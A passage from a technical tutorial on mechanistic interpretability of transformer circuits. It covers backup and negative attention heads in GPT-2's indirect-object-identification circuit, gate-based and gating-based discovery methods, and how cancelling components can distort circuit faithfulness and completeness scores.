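Gong and colleagues then tested whether adding the top eight heads makes a circuit without backups more complete. They measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when both lose the name movers. Incompleteness dropped from 0.47 to 0.24 when they added the eight heads, but was 0.50 when they added random heads. However, heads chosen only by their effect after the removal lowered it to 0.18, even though just one of them was a documented backup. Lower incompleteness therefore doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones.

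Outside IOI, the evidence is weaker. In eight other models with up to eight billion parameters, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. With these removed, also removing the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest hurt performance more than removing ten random heads in all eight models. However, single ablation picked a more damaging set than CoAx in three of the models, and GradDrop did slightly better than CoAx on average. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, a head's score only weakly predicted how much repair it carried (average rank correlation 0.12).

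### Growing effects, shrinking effects and negative heads

CoAx ranks components by how much their effects grow, so it's well suited to backups. A negative head may do the opposite, because its effect shrinks when the prediction it opposes disappears. The next table applies the method to the simple examples, using the square of the effect as its size. (With only two tokens, CoAx's measure is proportional to this.)

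| Removed first | Component scored | Effect before | Effect after | CoAx score | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Backup R | 0 | 2.7 | 7.29 | 2.7 |
| M | Suppressor N | −2.7 | 0 | −7.29 | 2.7 |
| N | M | 0.3 | 3 | 8.91 | 2.7 |
| One of two required components | The other one | 3 | 0 | −9 | −3 |

If the analyst supplies M, the suppressor N gets a strongly negative score and ranks near the bottom. A component whose effect changes sign gets a positive score only if its new effect is larger in magnitude than the old one. In the earlier noising experiments, removing the name movers changed head 10.7's effect from −1.25 to +0.27. The squared effect fell from 1.56 to 0.07, so 10.7 would also rank low if the score were based on the logit difference. CoAx measures the whole output, so its score for the head could differ.

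A low rank alone doesn't identify a suppressor either, because the effects of components that work together with the primary set also shrink. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, act through the name movers, so they have less effect once the name movers are ablated. The signed change in the last column separates the two cases, since it is positive for suppressors and backups and negative for components that need the primary set. Calculating it requires no extra runs, only a signed score such as the logit difference.

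For example, one of the rival scores in Gong and colleagues' tests ranks heads by the signed change in their direct effect on the logit difference, and its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7. They count this against the score because they were looking for backup heads, but the result is useful to an analyst looking for cancellation.

The same experiments suggest that searching only for backup heads would miss much of the compensation. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16. That group includes both negative heads, which probably account for much of the change, though the study doesn't report their separate contributions.

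The third row of the table suggests a better way to use the method to find components like M. Suppressors already stand out in single ablations because removing them improves the score. If the analyst supplies the suppressor as the primary set, M's effect grows from 0.3 to 3 and M ranks first. Gong and colleagues didn't test this, but it should work on IOI, where the earlier interaction results imply that removing head 10.7 first would raise the joint effect of the name movers by 1.52.

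### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Another approach compares noising with denoising instead of ablating a known set. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use three kinds of gate to describe how the edges entering a component combine. Two are the AND and OR gates described earlier, and the third is the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own amount.

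They illustrate the gates with two heads that each write 1, except that the second writes 1.5 in the ADDER gate:

| Inputs present | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising misses the OR gate and denoising misses the AND gate, but both detect the ADDER gate, because removing or restoring either input changes its output. A greedy pruning algorithm can still find one edge of the gate it would otherwise miss, because removing the first edge makes the second necessary. Which edge it keeps depends on the order in which it tests them.

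Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and sort the edges by which search finds them. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate. The two searches need to return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, some ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising circuit and look like AND edges.

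To obtain a single circuit, they combine the two tests:

- In ACDC, they add the increase in KL divergence from the noising test to the increase from the denoising test, and compare the sum with the threshold.
- In edge attribution patching, they add the estimates from the clean and corrupted runs.
- In Edge Pruning, they learn a separate mask for each test and average the two.

They tried all three on GPT-2 small with the tasks of IOI, comparing years, and grammatical agreement. At the same number of edges, removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that it left fewer alternative routes in the model. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 repeated runs. Their circuit faithfulness was about the same as with noising alone, except with edge attribution patching, where it improved. Circuits found by denoising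 alone had clearly lower circuit faithfulness.

On IOI, the gates also matched the heads' known roles well. An OR gate's inputs almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup head. AND gates tended to combine inputs from heads with different functions.

### Subtraction doesn't fit any of the gates

The output in the three-node example receives 3 from M and −2.7 from N. This isn't an AND gate, because removing N doesn't stop M from having an effect, and it isn't an OR gate, because removing either edge changes the output. It resembles an ADDER gate, but the output is greatest with M alone, whereas Chen, Zhu and colleagues say in the conference version of the paper that an ADDER gate has its greatest effect only when all inputs are present.

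The sorting procedure would still label both edges ADDER. Removing M's edge to the output changes the output from 0.3 to −2.7, and removing N's edge changes it to 3. Restoring either edge in a corrupted run also has a large effect. Both searches therefore find both edges, but the label doesn't show that one input subtracts from the other.

Removing both edges at once would reveal the difference. In a true ADDER gate, removing two edges changes the output more than removing one. For M and N, removing one changes it by about 3, but removing both changes it by only 0.3. Chen and colleagues ran this test on randomly chosen edges and found that removing two ADDER edges typically had a larger effect than removing one. A few of the gates could still subtract, so it's worth checking individual gates for cases where removing both edges has a smaller effect than removing one.

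The procedure works less well on whole components. If N responds to M on both prompts, noising and denoising M each change the output by only 0.3, so both searches can miss M. Adding signed estimates can also hide a component, because effects with opposite signs partly cancel. For example, head 9.6 had earlier measured effects of −0.473 under noising and +1.085 under denoising, which sum to 0.612, while their absolute values sum to 1.558.

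Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which requires exactly one input to be present. They argue that their three categories cover every edge in the two circuits. This is true by construction, since every edge must appear in the first circuit, the second or both. But it doesn't show that every edge behaves like its assigned gate.

### Causal head gating

The third approach adjusts all the heads at once. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and leave the model's weights unchanged. They first train the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible. Then they continue training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1, which gives each head a gate value G⁺, and once with a slight push towards 0, which gives it a value G⁻.

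| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

The two pushes are needed because a gate could be near 1 even if nothing depends on it. A facilitating head's gate stays near 1 even when pushed toward 0, an interfering head's gate stays near 0 even when pushed toward 1, and an irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed.

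The three-node example with gates m and n has the same formula as with a learned mask, Y = 3m − 2.7mn. If a higher output always makes the right answer more likely, training again sets m to 1 and n to 0. As long as both pushes are weak, M counts as facilitating and N as interfering. Joint training therefore recovers M, although ablating M alone in the intact model has little effect.

This can fail when the suppression is useful, as it is for head 10.7 on ordinary text. Suppose an output of 0.3 is best. The push towards 1 would favour m = n = 1, and the push towards 0 would favour m = 0.1 and n = 0. Both settings give 0.3, so M would have an irrelevance score of 0.9 and N would have 1. A pair that cancels to the right degree can therefore look irrelevant even though both components are active.

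Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. On syntax and common sense, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating and nearly two thirds were irrelevant, with a score of at least 0.5 needed to count as either. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating and 39% were irrelevant.

But the roles varied considerably between the ten training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. These are the percentages for the model with eight billion parameters:

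| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

Across all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several overlapping circuits that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if either A or B is enough alone, the push towards 0 can switch off either one, and the random seed may decide which.

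An interfering label from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a head is a negative head. Few heads interfered in every run, perhaps because these tasks have no close equivalent of head 10.7 on IOI, or because the training often reaches the same output in other ways.

To validate the scores, Nam and colleagues switched individual heads on and off while holding the other gates at their G⁺ values. Performance fell when they removed facilitating heads, rose when they removed interfering ones and barely changed when they removed irrelevant ones. This confirms a head's role in that setting but not in the intact model. Separately, heads that earlier patching methods had identified also tended to have high facilitation scores.

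The method needs no corrupted prompts or single-word answers, and training takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But it doesn't show what a head computes or which other head it interacts with, so researchers still need targeted ablations to find out.

### An order of work on a limited budget

For a model the size of GPT-2 small, an analyst can get most of the benefit of joint ablation without testing every pair:

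1. Ablate each head alone, keeping the sign, and calculate its direct effect from the intact run. Negative total effects point to suppressors. A direct effect much larger than the total effect points to a component that something else is masking.
2. Ablate the suspected suppressors together, then ablate every other head in addition. Components whose effects grow may be ones that the suppressors were hiding.
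3. Put the suppressors back, ablate the main components found so far, and scan the remaining heads again. Keep the signed change as well as the change in size, so that the results include both backups and suppressors.
4. Measure pairwise interactions among the strongest candidates only, and use path patching to find out which component responds to which.

With two suppressors and three main components, the first three steps take 429 ablated runs per prompt. Testing all pairs among a dozen candidates adds 66. The total of 495 is less than 5% of the runs needed to test every pair of heads.

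In larger models, or when scanning single neurons, even one scan may take too much compute, and the gradient version of steps 2 and 3 is a sensible substitute. Gong and colleagues got a ROC-AUC of 0.911 by taking the difference between ordinary attribution patching scores before and after removing the name movers, which takes only a few passes through the model. If the task doesn't allow matched prompts or a clear wrong answer, causal head gating can supply the first list of candidates, preferably from several training runs.

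Some of the budget is worth reserving for a control that repeats the scan after ablating a few unrelated heads whose removal does similar damage. This shows how much growth to expect from damage alone. A candidate that grows just as much in the control probably isn't responding to the components under study.

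## Judging a finished circuit when its parts can cancel

Once researchers have a circuit, they usually measure its circuit faithfulness in one of two ways:

gap = full model's logit difference − circuit's logit difference

share recovered = 100% × circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

On these two measures, the 26-head IOI circuit scored 0.46 and 87%. Both are net totals, so the effects of omitted components can cancel out.

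### How a wrong circuit gets a good score

Suppose M writes 3, a helper H writes 1, and a weak suppressor N reads M and writes −M/3, which is −1. The full output is 3.

| Circuit | Left out | Output | Gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | H and N | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| M and H | N | 4 | −1 | 133% |
| M and N | H | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| M, H and N | Nothing | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The first circuit gets a perfect score although it omits two components that each write a third of the output. Adding H, which does contribute, makes the score worse. Leaving out only the suppressor pushes the score above 100%, and an analyst who assumes that higher is better would choose that circuit. In practice, some of the circuits that Conmy and colleagues found by optimising the logit difference scored above 360%.

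Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the gap equals the sum of the omitted components' separate effects plus all the interactions among them. The IOI circuit omits 118 heads, so a small gap could mean that all these terms are small or that large ones offset each other. The interactions can be sizeable. When GPT-2 small compares years, ablating one early MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107.

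The IOI task may be a real example of offsetting omissions. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one with half as many heads. The naive circuit leaves out both negative heads, all eight backup heads and three minor ones, yet its gap is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Leaving out backup heads should lower the logit difference and leaving out negative heads should raise it, so the two omissions may largely cancel. The gap alone can't confirm this, but the circuit with the smaller gap is clearly not the one that contains more of the mechanism.

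### Knocking out the circuit, the rest and everything

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also noised whole groups of heads, at every position, on their 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This isn't due to a few odd sentences, since it holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This gives the interaction between the circuit and the other heads:

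3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51

(The published value is −2.52, because the inputs here are rounded.)

Ablating the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 4.75 − 3.68 = 1.07 when the circuit is already ablated. The same heads support the right name with the circuit in place and the wrong name, "John", without it. If they merely needed the circuit to be useful, ablating them after the circuit would change nothing, and the interaction would be −1.44. The remaining −1.07 comes from their support for "John".

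The numbers make sense if the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Ablating the circuit would then leave about −1.2, a clear preference for "John". Ablating everything would leave about −0.1, as we would expect when no head carries information about the names in the sentence.

The gap in circuit faithfulness, 1.44 here, is defined as the effect of ablating the outside heads while the circuit is intact, so it does not measure what those heads do without the circuit. The share of the behaviour attributed to the circuit therefore depends on how it is measured. On its own, the circuit produces 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 of the 3.68 that all the heads contribute together, or 61%. Ablating it removes 4.75, or 129%. The difference between these percentages is the size of the interaction divided by 3.68, so quoting only one of them hides the interaction.

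Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had seen a similar pattern when they ablated edges. For the IOI circuit and a circuit that compares years, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when they replaced the edges' values with values from a sentence with different key words, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

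### How the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 for the same 26 heads that have a gap of 1.44 in the newer experiment. The two studies used different replacement values and treated positions in the sentence differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied such choices one at a time on the IOI circuit:

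- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing values with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring which positions each head belongs to gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more reference sentences gave higher scores.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention the right answer first.

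The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges and respects positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues note that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

Copy suppression may be one reason an edge-level score can exceed 100%. An edge-level test also cuts any connection between two circuit heads that isn't in the circuit. If it cuts the connection from name mover 9.9 to negative head 10.7, then 10.7 loses some of the input that makes it attend to "Mary", and the logit difference rises even though both heads are still in the circuit.

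The type of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny compiled model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Swapping in the edge's value from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same type of ablation as the algorithms.

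Shi and colleagues used formal statistical tests instead of a single score, and the IOI circuit failed all three strict tests. It performed worse than the full model, knocking it out left some task information in the rest of the model, and it contained unnecessary edges. Removing about 20% of its edges had little effect on its faithfulness. But the circuit still matched the model better than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges did.

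Circuit faithfulness rose and fell as more edges were removed, instead of declining steadily, and this has been attributed to the negative heads. When someone builds a circuit by adding components, reaching a high enough score therefore doesn't mean the circuit is complete, because the score may pass 100% and come back down as more are added.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

A circuit can also match the model on average without matching it on individual prompts. For example, a circuit that recovers 50% on half of the prompts and 150% on the other half could average 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores on the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of per cent.

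A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues used the second and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

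One of Shi and colleagues' strict tests has a similar weakness. It checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The circuit that alternates between 50% and 150% would pass, because the test doesn't measure how large the differences are. Averaging the absolute or squared difference across prompts avoids the problem, because errors of opposite sign then add up instead of cancelling.

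Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a more demanding test, but it can also miss cancelling errors. Researchers state a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses. They then split the network so that every path has its own copy of the input, and replace each copy with another input that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis passes if average performance holds up. Miller and colleagues call the approach rigorous but left it out of their experiments because the number of paths often makes it impractical.

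Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, while everything else contributes 2. The logit difference is then 3 on half of the prompts and 1 on the others. If the hypothesis wrongly treats the component as irrelevant, scrubbing replaces its output with its output on a random prompt. The logit difference is still 3 or 1 equally often, but not always on the same prompts as before. The average stays at 2, and with only two possible answers, the average loss doesn't change either, so the false hypothesis passes. Comparing each prompt's scrubbed result with its original result would expose the error, because half of the results change by 2.

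Errors can also cancel within a single prompt. If the hypothesis wrongly omits both the helper H and the suppressor N, and scrubbing removes equal amounts of each, the output doesn't change.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues knew that circuit faithfulness wasn't enough, because a circuit without backup heads can match the intact model. They therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when both lose the same components. For any set K of components from the circuit,

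incompleteness = |circuit's score without K − full model's score without K|

This has to be small for every K. Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter, at least after some other set K has been removed:

minimality score = |circuit's score without K − circuit's score without K and v|

The circuit that consists of M alone has a perfect circuit faithfulness score. It is also minimal, because removing M takes its output from 3 to 0. The minimality test can't reveal that H and N are missing, because it only measures the circuit's output. The completeness test can, because it also removes M from the full model. This stops N from writing, so H's contribution of 1 remains with nothing to cancel it, while the circuit's output is 0.

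Completeness works here because N responds to M. If N always wrote −1, the full model without M would also give 1 − 1 = 0, and the circuit would pass. Completeness therefore detects omitted components that cancel each other only if removing parts of the circuit stops them from cancelling. This is likely for the negative heads, which respond to the name movers, but much less likely for many small contributions that cancel by chance.

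Minimality still helps justify including components with small individual effects, such as backup heads. For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues took K to be the other heads with the same role. Some heads needed a more carefully chosen K, but with a suitable K, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness results were mixed. The circuit has 2^26, or about 67 million, subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. Ten random subsets and each group of heads with the same role all gave small differences. They then built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious interpretation.

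The naive circuit did much worse on random subsets and on whole groups, which shows that completeness tests can detect problems that were not apparent from the small gap of 0.1. But the targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so passing on random subsets is weak evidence of completeness. A completeness result is hard to assess without knowing how the researchers chose the subsets.

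### When more interventions settle which circuit is right

Completeness compares the circuit with the model under additional interventions. A proof in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why this helps, using an example with two pathways that are redundant rather than opposing. An input X is either 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Components outside the circuit are set to 0, and intervening on them doesn't change the circuit's prediction.

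| | Output with no intervention | With A set to 1 | With B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | X |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three of the circuits match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so no preference that treats them alike could break the tie. Once the test includes setting A and B to 1, only the circuit with both components matches. Setting A to 0 would also rule out the circuit with only A, as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does.

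The same reasoning applies to M, H and N. If N responds to M, setting M to 0 distinguishes the M-only circuit, which outputs 0, from the complete circuit, which outputs 1, like the model. If N writes a fixed −1, no intervention on M can distinguish them, but setting H to 0 does, because it lowers the model's output from 3 to 2 and leaves the M-only circuit's prediction at 3. An analyst therefore also has to intervene on omitted components, which the completeness test does not include.

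As long as some candidate fits every test exactly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit. The interventions settle the question if only one circuit remains. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. The proof is limited in practice because researchers have to know which interventions will separate the candidates, which is an open problem in large networks. Real circuits also rarely match the model exactly, so the best one may depend on how much weight each intervention gets.

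### Do negative heads belong in the circuit?

Researchers disagree about whether a circuit should contain only the components that perform the task or everything that shapes the output. Wang and colleagues counted the negative heads as part of the IOI circuit, but searches that keep only helpful components leave them out.

The best argument for leaving them out is that a circuit should explain how the model gets the answer. The simple procedure that solves the IOI task doesn't require lowering the score of the right name. Head 10.7 also isn't specific to this task, since it suppresses repeated tokens in all sorts of text. If every component that affects the output counted, a circuit could grow to include much of the model and would no longer explain anything in particular.

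In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) groups heads that tend to be active together, ablates each group and compares the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size. A group counts as a circuit only if ablating it raises the loss and lowers both accuracy and the correct token's logit. Ablating one group in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, lowered the loss, so Xu didn't count that group as a circuit.

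But whether a component helps or hurts depends on the text. Head 10.7 helps on ordinary text and hurts on IOI, so it could pass Xu's test on one dataset and fail it on the other.

The argument for including negative heads is that a circuit should explain what the model does, and these heads are part of the reason the full model doesn't prefer "Mary" more strongly. They also matter for predicting the effects of interventions, since someone who weakens the name movers without knowing about the negative heads will expect a much larger drop in logit difference than occurs. If a circuit without negative heads matches the model's logit difference, it must also be missing components that raise the difference, or the ablation itself must have lowered it.

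Both positions are reasonable, but they require different tests. An analyst can leave out the negative heads when claiming only that certain components are enough to do the task. A score of 133% is consistent with that claim, but it isn't evidence that the circuit reproduces the model. The circuit has to include the negative heads if the claim is that it reproduces the model or predicts how the model responds to changes. Without them, a score close to 100% doesn't prove that nothing important is missing. When in doubt, an analyst can report the circuit with the negative heads marked separately and give the score with and without them.

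### What to report

A report on a circuit should state:

- whether the claim is that the circuit can do the task or that it reproduces the model, and for which prompts
- whether the ablation replaces heads or edges, with what values, and at which positions
- the formula for the score, including the order of averaging, and how much the score varies between prompts
- the helpful and harmful effects of omitted components as separate totals, such as +1 and −1 instead of 0
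- the effects of ablating the circuit, everything outside it, and both together
- the largest incompleteness found, and how the researchers searched for it
- the score with and without negative components
- any other circuits that fit about as well
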